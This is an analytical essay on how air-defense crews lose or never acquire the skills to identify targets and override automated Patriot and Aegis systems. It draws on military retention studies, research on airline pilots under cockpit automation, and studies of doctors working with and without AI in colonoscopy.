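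The word "cognitive" covers memorizing nonsense syllables, following a sequence of menus and applying a well-understood rule, and there is no reason to expect these to fade at the same rate. On the captains' written test, 69 percent knew the maximum size of a certain kind of message right after the course. Eight weeks later 24 percent did, about what guessing would produce on a question with four choices. But the share who could explain what the line-of-sight tool does rose from 48 to 67 percent over the same period. Goodwin and colleagues observe that the captains did fairly well on questions that touched on their general military knowledge.

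People seem to forget isolated numbers but remember ideas that connect to the rest of their work. If so, a Patriot operator would probably keep a general sense of how airliners and ballistic missiles move, but forget the details of rarely used settings and identification procedures. This is an extrapolation, and it doesn't cover the hardest case, since none of these tests measured whether people could decide within seconds if an ambiguous track was hostile. An operator who remembers the rule for identifying an aircraft may still struggle to apply it while other things are happening on the screen.

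There is also some evidence that people lose accuracy faster than speed. Tatel reports that in the 1998 meta-analysis, performance fell by 1.02 SD on tasks scored for accuracy and by only 0.33 SD on tasks scored for speed. The meta-analysis had predicted this difference, on the grounds that learners often reach their best accuracy early in training and take it for mastery. Tatel's own monthly rates differ much less, and he doubts that the two measures are comparable, since people can trade one for the other. If the difference is real, an air-defense crew that still works quickly can look competent in an exercise while misidentifying more tracks than it used to.

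### The Army's method for predicting decay

In the 1980s the Army wanted to know which skills its soldiers would soon forget, without testing everyone on everything. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) gave trainers a questionnaire for this. An expert on a task answers up to ten questions about it and adds up the points. The lower the total, the faster soldiers are expected to forget the task. A table converts the total into the predicted percentage of soldiers who will still be able to do the task after a gap of up to a year, assuming all could do it at the start.

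These are the points for the features in the first six questions:

| Feature of the task | Easiest to remember | Hardest to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist or other memory aid | 57 (excellent) | 0 (none) |
| Number of steps | 25 (one) | 0 (more than ten) |
| Order of steps | 10 (any order works) | 0 (some steps have a fixed order and some don't) |
| Built-in signs that a step was right | 22 (for every step) | 0 (for none) |
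| Time limit | 40 (none) | 0 (hard to meet) |

The other four questions cover the task's mental demands, the number and difficulty of the facts it requires, and how much physical control it takes.

A twelve-step procedure scores 0 in this table if soldiers must carry it out from memory, in a partly fixed order, with a tight time limit and no sign of whether each step has worked. The same procedure scores 97 if they have an excellent checklist and no time limit. (With an excellent checklist, the rater skips the questions about steps, order and signs of success.) This suggests that a checklist is a simple remedy for some kinds of forgetting, but it works best where there is time to read. A crew can use one to set up its equipment, but an incoming missile limits how long the crew can spend reading during an engagement.

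Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues tested the method on field artillery tasks in *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (1985). According to Goodwin, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was generally around 0.90, out of a maximum of 1. But a correlation can be high even if every prediction is too optimistic. In the experiment with the tank crews' map system, the method predicted that soldiers would retain 67 percent of the overlay skills and 92 percent of the report skills after 30 days. They retained 48 and 77 percent, though only the second shortfall was statistically significant. Some of the error may have come from quirks of the software, such as a "send" button that did not send overlays.

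Goodwin mentions that the method has also helped researchers study air-defense missile crews, but he gives no results for them. It may not handle their hardest task, identifying aircraft, well. Under its rules a step must have an observable beginning and end, so identifying a tank counts as one step, however many decisions the soldier makes. Identifying an aircraft on a radar display would presumably count as one step too, so it would get the full 25 points for simplicity. The rater would then skip the question about signs of success, which is one of the strongest predictors of forgetting, even though an operator who mislabels a track may get no sign of the mistake until the missile hits. The questions about mental demands would lower the score again, but perhaps not by enough.

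Rose and colleagues also tell raters to judge each task as soldiers do it in a test, not in an operation. The two are much the same for changing a tire, but an air-defense task could look durable because the test is easy.

*Measuring Learning Transfer and Decay From Initial Skill Training* (Sayala, Carey and Stoloff, 2010) describes the Navy's use of a version of the method. Panels of senior specialists rated 99 skills from three shipboard trades, two in engines and machinery and one in internal communications. For 69 of the skills, the estimated chance of serious decay after six months without use was 5 percent or less. Many of the other 30 were troubleshooting tasks. The panels judged that sailors were very likely to lose every skill that had complex mental demands or that they used less than once a year.

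That description seems to fit stopping a wrong engagement, though it rests on the panels' opinions, and nobody tested any sailors. The same people rated both the features of each skill and how likely it was to decay, so the link between the two partly reflects what experienced sailors believe about forgetting. Nobody in the three trades fights the ship from the combat information center.

### Familiar and unfamiliar battles

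*Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* (Arthur, Day and colleagues, 2007), a study for the Air Force, describes the experiment most like an Aegis watch. In it, 192 paid volunteers at two universities, who had probably never been on a warship, learned to play *Jane's Fleet Command*, a computer game of modern naval warfare that the US Naval Academy has also used for training. Players direct ships, aircraft and submarines. They gain points for destroying enemy forces and completing their mission, and lose points for destroying friendly or neutral forces.

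The volunteers trained for about ten hours. One group spread the sessions over two weeks, and the other did them in one week. Then everyone stopped training for eight weeks.

When they returned, they first played a mission of the same kind as their last one in training. The two-week group's average score barely changed, from 20.1 to 19.0, while the one-week group's fell from 15.6 to 11.0, or about 0.25 SD. So a complex command skill can survive two months of disuse quite well, at least when the battle is familiar and training was not too compressed.

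The volunteers had not played the next mission before the break. They had to use unfamiliar equipment, find an enemy fleet with a different kind of defense, and protect their own ships from two attacks at once. Both groups did badly, averaging about −14, and the advantage of the longer training schedule had disappeared. The mission was new and the hardest of the six, so the low scores don't measure how much the volunteers had forgotten. However, doing well on the familiar mission did not guarantee doing well on this one. Scores at the end of training only weakly predicted performance after the break, with a correlation of 0.27 for the familiar mission and 0.14 for the unfamiliar one.

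During the eight weeks, some of the volunteers watched videos of about ten minutes each that showed bad play, explained what was wrong with it and then showed good play. The videos made no difference on the familiar mission, but on the unfamiliar one, those who watched scored 0.38 SD higher than those who didn't. Some had chosen to watch, and they were more confident and keener to learn than those who declined. But the 60 who had to watch also did better, averaging −10.3 against −16.7 for people who saw no videos.

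The volunteers were students and other civilians with a few hours' experience, so the figures can't be applied directly to a naval officer with eighteen years' service. The pattern still matters for air defense, because a crew that handles a standard attack well after a long gap has shown only that it remembers the standard attack. Engagements in which people have to overrule the computer are more like the second mission.

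### Skills that belong to the crew

An engagement also requires teamwork, and the available experiments give little sign that teamwork is more fragile than individual skill, even though it depends on several people's memories at once. In both the oil-rig experiment and the earlier command-and-control one, teams initially lost about as much as individuals. The Navy's panels also didn't think it mattered whether sailors performed a task alone or together. But the experiments compared overall scores, so a team that had forgotten how to coordinate could look the same as a team whose members had each become a little slower.

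I am more cautious about Patriot crews than these results would suggest. Drzymala and colleagues found that many crews learn to coordinate by trial and error over repeated exercises. If one member leaves, the replacement may be fully skilled and still not know who in this crew watches what, so the crew can get worse at its job even though no one has forgotten anything. Combat experience protects against this only temporarily, because the crew members who have it eventually leave.

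The other feature is double-hatting, in which an operator takes on a crewmate's tasks. Soldiers told the researchers that operators will inevitably have to do this at some point. The tactical control officer, for example, may have to do the assistant's work, including reloading and turning the launchers. An officer who practices only their own tasks can have a retention interval of a few days for those tasks and a year or more for the assistant's.

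Vigilance doesn't fit the pattern of the other skills. Patriot soldiers seldom practice it except on deployment, where they typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, so it is hard to train at home. The more experienced interviewees noticed that people become less vigilant and rely more on the automation during long periods at the console. This decline happens over hours and is closer to fatigue than to skill decay, so it could affect a crew that fought last week as easily as one that has never fired.

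### Is manual skill obsolete?

One could accept all of this and still argue that the decay no longer matters, because ballistic missiles leave crews no time to engage manually. If crews will never fight that way, there is little reason to worry that they have forgotten how.

I think practice can do little to make manual firing fast enough against a volley of ballistic missiles. In the Aegis demonstration, a manual shot took up to a minute and an automatic one took a few seconds, so cutting the manual time to forty seconds would not close the gap. Some of the hand skills that older operators are proud of may be obsolete.

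The argument is much weaker for the aircraft, drones and cruise missiles that Patriot and Aegis crews also face, because some of these leave time for a person to act. Drzymala and colleagues describe protecting friendly aircraft as the tactical control officer's primary job. The argument also depends on the track really being a ballistic missile. If the computer has mislabeled a friendly jet as one, the shortage of time comes from that mistake, and the crew needs exactly the skill being dismissed.

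Much of the work also happens before anything is in flight. Someone has to choose the mode, enter the airspace orders and notice when a fault is degrading the radar. Faster missiles make this preparation more important because they leave less time to correct mistakes. The automation also depends on good information. The soldiers interviewed mostly thought identifying tracks was manageable if they followed procedure, but said problems could arise if the main communications link failed or several tasks came at once. Both seem likely in a heavy attack.

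So the objection holds for one part of manual engagement, firing quickly by hand, but not for identifying targets.

### Judging without firing

This raises the question of whether a crew could stop running engagements by hand and still tell when the automation is wrong. The two skills overlap but are not the same. Both require operators to identify the target for themselves. To catch the computer's mistakes, operators must also know how it reached its answer and what might have caused an error, but they don't need to prepare a shot quickly.

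Some findings suggest that a person can operate a system well but diagnose its problems poorly, and can get better at diagnosis without more hands-on practice. Goodwin cites a 1996 study of an Army digital system in which general knowledge of computer networks helped people learn to troubleshoot the software but not to operate it. In a comparison of teaching methods he also describes, software learners who had to work out their own errors later remembered more of the steps and were better at spotting mistakes than learners whose instructors corrected them at once. And the volunteers who watched videos of the naval game improved at an unfamiliar battle without touching the controls.

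These are studies of software and games, and most concern learning rather than forgetting. Bainbridge's warning about systems "riding on the skills" of former manual operators suggests the opposite. A supervisor's sense that a track "looks wrong" may come from having personally identified hundreds of tracks, and it might fade, or never form, in someone who has only watched a computer identify them.

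Both could be true, because they concern different parts of the manual job. It is much more plausible that judgment depends on practice at identification than on practice at the switches. If so, a crew that lets the computer fire but regularly identifies each track itself might keep its judgment for a long time, while a crew that also leaves identification to the computer would lose the practice its judgment depends on. To test this properly, researchers would have to deprive some crews of switch practice and others of identification practice for several months, then show them all a mislabeled track. None of the experiments above did so.

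Even a crew with excellent judgment needs the manual skill to stop an engagement in time. This skill should be among the most durable because it takes few steps. The Army's method gives it a high score for that, but no points for its deadline.

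## Whether supervising automation counts as practice

Most of the experiments described so far kept people away from a task and tested them when they came back. Patriot and Aegis crews, by contrast, spend whole shifts at the console, reading the displays they would use in a battle, while the computer does part of the work. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of skill-retention research by a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, names two settings where keeping up a skill is a particular problem, and peacetime air-defense crews work in both: military tasks that a soldier may never perform for real, and automated systems whose operators rarely need their manual skills.

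If supervising automation counts as practice, a crew that does it daily has a retention interval of about a day, and skill decay is a minor worry. Otherwise, the interval for some skills starts at the crew's last exercise or even its last course.

### What a watch exercises

Thomas Sheridan, who devised the ten-step scale of automation, also listed the jobs that automation leaves to people. In Hawley and colleagues' summary, a supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the experience.

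On a quiet shift, a Patriot crew monitors a lot, plans and instructs a little, and stays used to reporting to headquarters. But it has almost nothing to intervene in and little to learn from. When the computer labels every airliner correctly and the crew agrees each time, the crew finds out very little about its own judgment.

The skills that go unused are mostly the ones an operator would need to handle a mistaken engagement. An operator may go years without having to choose between conflicting sources about a track, override the computer's label, or fire manually.

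Some of the routine work may not be practice either. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Hawley and colleagues point out that people can write entries without thinking about what the entries mean. They also warn that automation gives crew members less reason to talk to one another, so their coordination may fade. A Patriot crew that reports fluently to headquarters could still be out of practice at discussing a doubtful track inside the van.

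Crews that have recently seen combat have had far more to do, but a ship's crew that fought mainly in Auto-Special got practice at overriding the computer only if something went wrong.

### Decay, lost awareness and overtrust

Suppose a Patriot system in automatic mode labels a friendly jet as a missile, and the operator does nothing before the launcher fires. The operator may have forgotten how to check the label, may not have been following events, or may have trusted the computer too much to check. A console recording would look much the same in each case, but a trainer could tell the three causes apart by changing the conditions.

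To test for skill decay, the trainer would put a rested operator in a simulator, point to the track and say that its label is doubtful. This rules out inattention and trust in the label as explanations for a failure. An operator who used to pass this test and now can't remember another way to check the track's identity has lost a skill.

An operator who has lost awareness would pass that test but miss the same track in the tenth hour of an uneventful watch. If the trainer froze the screen and asked where the friendly aircraft were, the operator wouldn't know. With a minute to catch up, they would handle the track correctly. Hawley interprets the general's "one minute of panic" as this kind of scramble to rebuild a picture of the battle. Even highly motivated people struggle to watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour, according to research that Hawley and colleagues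 cite.

An operator who overtrusts the system knows where the aircraft are and how to check an identity, but sees no need to check because the computer has already given an answer. A trainer could test for overtrust by mentioning that the computer mislabeled two tracks that morning. If the operator then checks the label and gets it right, the operator still has the skill. Hawley writes that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq the Army wanted crews to trust Patriot without question, so a crew could overtrust the system by following instructions. Instructors have since taught trainees how to query the system about its labels.

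The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Practice restores a decayed skill, but an operator who loses track of events late in a shift may need shorter watches, and one who trusts the computer too much needs to see it fail.

Over time, though, each problem can cause the other. An operator who accepts every label stops checking identities, and after a year or two may no longer be able to check them well. The reverse can also happen, because someone who has forgotten how to check has little choice but to accept the label. The trainer's tests can therefore show an operator's current problem, but not how it began.

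### Airline pilots under cockpit automation

The closest evidence on people whose job is to supervise automation comes from airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year and almost 18,000 in their careers.

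The sixteen pilots had left much of the flying to automation. Eleven said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two said they also turned off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. None practiced navigating by radio beacon, which the flight management computer has replaced.

The pilots could still fly by hand. While arriving at the airport, they strayed more than ten knots from an assigned speed 15 percent of the time with the autopilot and flight director both off, and 8 percent of the time with the autopilot on, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did worst when they had to break off a landing and climb away while steering by the flight director's cues, missing 38 percent of their assigned speeds. They missed 6 percent when they flew the same maneuver without the flight director.

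They did much worse at navigating without the computer. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Almost all of them could tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point where they should break off the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

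Casner and colleagues also created three instrument faults, having turned off the system that would have warned the pilots about them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Compared other instruments | Left assigned altitude or heading, or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
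| False airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many were slow to identify the problem. All five pilots who did not look at the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they sorted out the problem.

Pilots who stop flying altogether show the same split between hand skills and mental ones. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which it appeared after only four months. If years of supervising leave pilots with the same weaknesses as months of not flying, supervising can't be very good practice for the mental side of flying.

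Whether supervising automation counts as practice may depend on how a pilot supervises. In a study by Casner and colleagues, an experimenter asked pilots every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 percent of the time when the computer navigated and 5 percent of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills if they follow closely what the automation does, but may lose them if they just let it run.

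That is plausible, but the correlations have another explanation. Pilots whose minds wandered in the simulator may have made mistakes that day because they lost awareness of the flight, without any long-term loss of skill. Reading out an altitude and then not flying to it looks more like a lapse of attention than like forgetting. Nobody had tested these sixteen pilots earlier in their careers, so their errors can't be compared with their earlier performance.

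The study is still a useful guide to missile crews, particularly busy ones. These pilots flew constantly but were weak at the tasks the computer normally did. A crew that has fought recently with a high level of automation could have the same weakness. A missile crew might even do worse, because it may have only seconds to act and because many Patriot operators lack the thorough manual practice that all of these pilots had before they came to rely on automation.

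Casner and colleagues also doubt that following the flight director's cues maintains a pilot's instrument-scanning skill, because the computer has already decided what the pilot should do. The same doubt applies to a Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode who approves the shots the computer recommends.

### Rarely used procedures in process control

Operators of chemical plants and power stations have a similar problem. The plant is mostly automated, but occasionally they must carry out a long procedure they have not used for months. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, used a simulated process-control task to study the effects of stress and refresher training on retention of such a procedure.

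The nearest equivalent in air defense is reconfiguring the system after a fault, which also requires crews to recall a fixed sequence they seldom use. Both involve stress, whereas most retention experiments test people who are calm. The comparison is weaker for identifying aircraft, which can't be done by following a fixed sequence.

The experiment also does not show whether watching a plant helps people remember how to run it. To find out, researchers would have to train two groups on the same procedure, have one group monitor the automated plant for some months while the other stayed away, and then have both carry out the procedure by hand. A similar experiment with Patriot simulators would be more useful than any comparison available now.

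### Doctors who work with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor decides what they are. An air-defense watch is similar in that a person searches a display for a few important objects while a computer marks some of them.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. The centers used the software on some days and not on others. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage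 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Skill decay is an unlikely explanation for this. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and they still did 47 percent of their procedures without AI after the software arrived, so they never stopped practicing. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI left them less motivated and less focused when they had to work without it. This would be related to overtrust, since the doctors would have kept their habit of leaving the searching to the computer when it was off.

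The software may not have caused the drop in detection. Poland suspended its colon-cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, or the doctors may have hurried, though the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took. Even with AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before they had the software. That difference could be chance, but AI raised detection in most earlier trials, so something else may have been lowering detection whether or not the AI was on.

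Two other studies found no decline. One of them, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors for three years at a center with AI in half of its examination rooms. Across 4,712 matched procedures, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were good at finding adenomas at the start kept improving. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Ordinary learning over the three years could also have offset a small loss of skill.

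In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI, over 5,013 procedures. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before they had AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but much of that rise disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

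This is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors had also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The final phase averaged each doctor's results over as many as 260 procedures, so a doctor who was rusty for the first ten could have recovered without noticeably changing the average.

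Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but temporary, which would reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of relying on AI could produce this pattern, and so could a slight loss of skill that a few weeks of normal work repaired.

For a missile crew, these studies are most relevant to losing the automation, for instance because a communications failure has cut off the data it needs. They are less relevant to a wrong label, since the doctors working without AI had no computer's answer to resist. Doctors also find something in a quarter or more of their patients, whereas a peacetime crew may see no hostile aircraft for years. The Polish result is a reason to check how well crews work without their automation, but it isn't good evidence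 that supervising destroys skill within months.

### Short spells of manual control

Many airlines let pilots switch off the automation now and then to stay in practice. Air-defense operators on routine duty could similarly turn off automatic identification for an hour, identify each track themselves, and then compare their answers with the computer's.

This would probably improve awareness immediately. The pilots' minds wandered less when they flew by hand, and Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which passing tasks back and forth between person and machine worked better than a fixed division. Operators would also learn where the computer tends to go wrong by comparing answers, which should make them less likely to overtrust it.

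It is much less certain that such spells preserve skill over years. In the simulator, pilots who said they practiced hand-flying did not fly significantly better than those who didn't. Pilots who had practiced dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's training did no better when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest this may be because the training covered only a few familiar failures. With only sixteen pilots, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. The colonoscopy results don't settle the question either. Doctors in Poland and at Okumura's center did around half of their work without AI, far more manual practice than an occasional hour, and detection fell in only one of the two places.

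The content of these spells of manual work is a bigger problem than their length. On a quiet day, the computer identifies almost every track correctly, so operators who identify tracks by hand will mostly practice confirming its answers. That may still help them notice an odd track, but a crew can't practice shooting at the airliners on its screen, and mislabeled tracks are too rare for operators to regularly practice overriding the computer.

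Short spells of practice would probably be enough to maintain ordinary identification skills in a crew that already had them. They would not be enough for handling conflicting identifications, overriding the automation or firing manually, which require practice with simulated targets or errors planted by a trainer. How often a crew would need that practice is unknown. Aviation rules offer a rough comparison. American pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but they can go only six months before losing the right to fly by instruments, which is mentally harder.

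A commander would have to decide when manual practice is safe, because a crew working by hand is slower and a real missile could arrive during the practice hour. An Aegis captain can reduce this risk by leaving the computer free to fire at missiles while the crew practices on aircraft. But if the computer then mistakes a friendly jet for a missile, it is free to fire at the jet, and the crew has to catch the error while practicing on other aircraft.

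## Telling lost skill from skill never learned

Occasional manual practice can preserve a skill only in operators who already have it. When a crew mishandles a track, its members may have forgotten what to do, never learned it, or learned it on an older version of the software.

Suppose three Patriot operators, Adams, Baker and Clark, each score 60 in a simulated air battle in which a competent operator scores 80. Adams scored 85 at the end of training two years ago and has since lost skill. Baker also scored 60 at the end of training, and so never reached the competent standard. Clark scored 85 at the end of training, but on the previous version of the software. Clark would still score 85 on a simulator running that version, and so has kept a skill that is now obsolete.

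| | Adams: lost | Baker: never learned | Clark: obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at end of training | High | Low | High, on the old software |
| Score today on the old software | Low | Low | High |
| Speed of retraining | Fast | About as slow as a newcomer's | Depends on how much has changed |
| Remedy | Refresher training | More initial training | Training on the changes |

The score at the end of training is the most important evidence, because without it Adams and Baker look the same. Retraining speed is weaker evidence, because a quick learner who never had the skill could look like an expert relearning it.

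The wrong remedy wastes time and can do harm. A refresher course that repeats familiar drills would leave Baker at 60. Running the course on an old simulator would strengthen the habits Clark needs to drop.

The scores also have to come from the same people. A battery's average can fall from 80 to 65 over two years without anyone forgetting anything, if its best operators leave and newcomers replace them. The battery has lost skill, but its newcomers need initial training rather than refresher training.

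*An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014) reviews research on Patriot and lists lack of expertise, skill decay and poor crew coordination as separate causes of mistaken engagements. Its evidence for decay is mostly indirect. It cites a prediction by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, that operators' performance would "diminish quickly after a period of nonuse". The institute based this on an Army model of forgetting and a description of the original Patriot engagement task. Such a model can suggest how fast a skill would fade, but not whether operators ever learned it.

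### The case that Patriot crews were undertrained

Hawley and his colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory thought many Patriot operators were like Baker. They began studying crews in 2004, after the friendly-fire shootdowns in Iraq, and relied on documents, interviews and their observations of training. Their argument is therefore about crews who served long before the fighting that started in late 2023.

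Part of the case concerns training time. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that an American officer with no Patriot experience could qualify as a tactical control officer in about eight months, half of it in a unit, and an enlisted soldier could qualify as a tactical control assistant in about nine. The enlisted course lasted 19 weeks, but more than half of it covered maintenance. At 40 hours a week, that left fewer than 380 hours for learning to fight an air battle. Four months of full-time practice in a unit would add roughly 700 hours.

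Hawley and colleagues compare the amount of practice a newly qualified assistant had with the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's estimate that becoming an entry-level expert in any complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. The assistant had done about a fifth of that minimum.

The paper also covers two organizations that train people for similar jobs. An Israeli Patriot control officer needed at least 31 months to qualify. Trainees began as junior assistants, and the best sergeants went on to officer training. New officers then spent a year in a unit, with a lot of simulator practice, and took a two-month tactics course before they could join a crew that answered real alerts. Officers who later failed a periodic exam came off alert duty automatically. American air traffic controllers took 28 to 40 months to qualify for high-altitude routes between airports, and had to repeat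 their on-the-job training if they moved to another center.

These comparisons show that the US Army put people in charge of a dangerous system unusually early. They don't show that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes. Some of the 31 months also went to general officer training, and Hawley and colleagues say that neither organization necessarily has the right answer. The 5,000-hour figure is a rule of thumb, and other researchers they cite put the requirement at 10,000 hours, depending on what counts as an expert.

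Some people in the Army would set a lower standard. An air defender quoted in Defense.info's *Visiting the US Army's "Silent Service"* thought it took four to six months to develop a well-trained crew, meaning one that knows its weapon, its enemy and its surroundings and can perform. This may not contradict Hawley's view, since a crew that performs well together in a standard battle may still be far from expert.

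The laboratory was just as worried about how crews spent their training time. The Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns had criticized Patriot training for its "rote drills". Crews practiced air battles much as they practiced packing up and moving the battery, as a routine to master. In many unit sessions, they played through a scenario without an expert watching closely who could explain their mistakes. Hawley and colleagues estimate that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognize it and start to game it. They warn that an operator could meet the standard for every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle as a whole.

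*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007; MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it) reports that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts in the engagement control station and the battalion's control center. In Army aviation, by contrast, warrant officers fly throughout their careers, while commissioned officers eventually move on to staff jobs and command. If a Patriot operator takes two years to become an entry-level expert and leaves the console after three, the Army gets one year of expert work.

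In 2017, Hawley traced part of the problem to the Army's complacency after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training, and it had not fully corrected this when he wrote. If he is right, the crews of 2003 could have been weaker than those of 1991 even if no individual operator had forgotten anything.

Automation can also prevent people from learning a skill. Operators of manual systems can start with simple situations and work up to hard ones, but an automated system often gives them no direct part in the process. Hawley and colleagues also cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who warns that information-filtering software can hide the cues newcomers need to learn from. It can also hide cues from experts, who then perform badly even though they still have their skills. These experts would perform well again as soon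 as the missing information came back, which would rule out skill decay.

### Adaptive expertise

A crew can be very good at everything it has practiced and still fail in a real battle. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) therefore distinguishes routine expertise, which is enough when things are as they appear, from adaptive expertise, a crew's ability to handle cases it has not trained for.

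They explain the difference with Klein's account of how experts decide under time pressure. Experts usually notice cues, recognize a pattern they have seen before, and recall what they did last time, instead of listing and comparing options. They then use their understanding of how the system works (their "mental model") to quickly imagine how that action would play out.

For example, an operator who sees a track labeled as a ballistic missile is usually right to treat it as an attack and prepare to fire. But suppose no other radar has reported the missile. An operator with only routine expertise may carry on because the rest of the pattern fits, while one with adaptive expertise notices the missing report, stops following the routine and asks what else could have produced the track. This takes some knowledge of how the radar and the computer go wrong, which drills on correctly labeled tracks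 don't teach.

Hawley and Mares recommend that crews first master the basics, then face increasingly unfamiliar and difficult scenarios, with an expert telling them immediately why each decision was right or wrong. Adding a few surprises from the last war isn't enough, because a surprise becomes another drill once a crew has met it several times. The Navy began its own research after one of its cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and more than ten years later it reached a similar conclusion about training Aegis crews.

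The laboratory's recommendations are plausible but rest largely on research in other fields. A direct test would give some Patriot crews this kind of training and others as many hours of ordinary drills, then compare them on scenarios neither group had seen.

Adaptive expertise also makes it harder to tell lost skill from skill never learned. If a crew passed its drills two years ago and now mishandles an ambiguous track, its old score doesn't show that it could ever have handled one. A record of recent combat doesn't show this either, unless the crew faced some ambiguous tracks. Soldiers the laboratory interviewed made a similar point when they compared the entry-level crew certificate to a learner's permit. A useful record would include a score on unfamiliar scenarios at the end of training. A later test would need different scenarios of equal difficulty, since the crew would have already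 seen the first set. To check that the two sets were equally difficult, trainers could start half the crews on one set and half on the other.

### When the software changes

The Army has upgraded Patriot repeatedly since the 1980s, and each upgrade can make some of what operators know obsolete. A change in the kinds of mistakes the computer makes is more serious than a relocated menu. For example, an operator might have learned from experience that the software often mislabels a certain type of aircraft. If a new version fixes that fault but introduces another, the operator would doubt labels that are correct and trust some that are wrong, and may not feel rusty enough to suspect a problem.

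The laboratory closely watched one such change, Post-Deployment Build 6, new Patriot software that the Army developed after the 2003 shootdowns to fix many of the faults that had shown up in Iraq. A test unit trained on it from fall 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley and Mares report that the unit completed its training events but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley writes that in the test itself, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent".

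Patriot crews fell short in testing even though they had just spent months training. This is probably the best evidence that they had problems other than skill decay, because a long period of disuse can't explain the result. It doesn't show whether the training was inadequate or old habits got in the way. Testing the same crews on the previous software would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. Some of the errors may not have been the crews' fault, because the system also dropped tracks and lost network connections.

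The laboratory's staff had already argued that Patriot training was inadequate, so they may have been quick to see the same problem again. But the Army Evaluation Center, which assessed the software separately, concluded that the software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

Training can also become outdated when a system is upgraded. Cobb and colleagues cite a criticism that the Army did not reassess what Patriot operators needed to learn during or after major upgrades. In that case, a new soldier could graduate with a high score in skills that were already out of date. Cobb and colleagues expected the problem to grow as the Army connected Patriot to a new command network, because soldiers would have to work with both old and new systems during a long transition.

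Crews that have recently fought with the current software are in a better position until its next major change. Their combat experience remains valuable after that, but some of what they learned about the computer may no longer be true.

### Aptitude and experience

Differences in ability between people can also look like differences in training. In *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, a RAND study for the Army, Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992) assessed enlisted operators with written tests of knowledge and simulated air battles. They compared the results with the operators' scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, the aptitude test the US military gives to recruits.

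Soldiers with higher aptitude scores did better on both measures. In the simulated battles, they could be expected to lose less of what they were defending, destroy more hostile aircraft and use their missiles more efficiently. The military groups aptitude scores into broad categories, such as the 50th to 64th percentile and the 65th to 92nd. Moving up one category improved performance at least as much as a year of operator experience or frequent training did. After aptitude, operator and unit experience had the most consistent effects.

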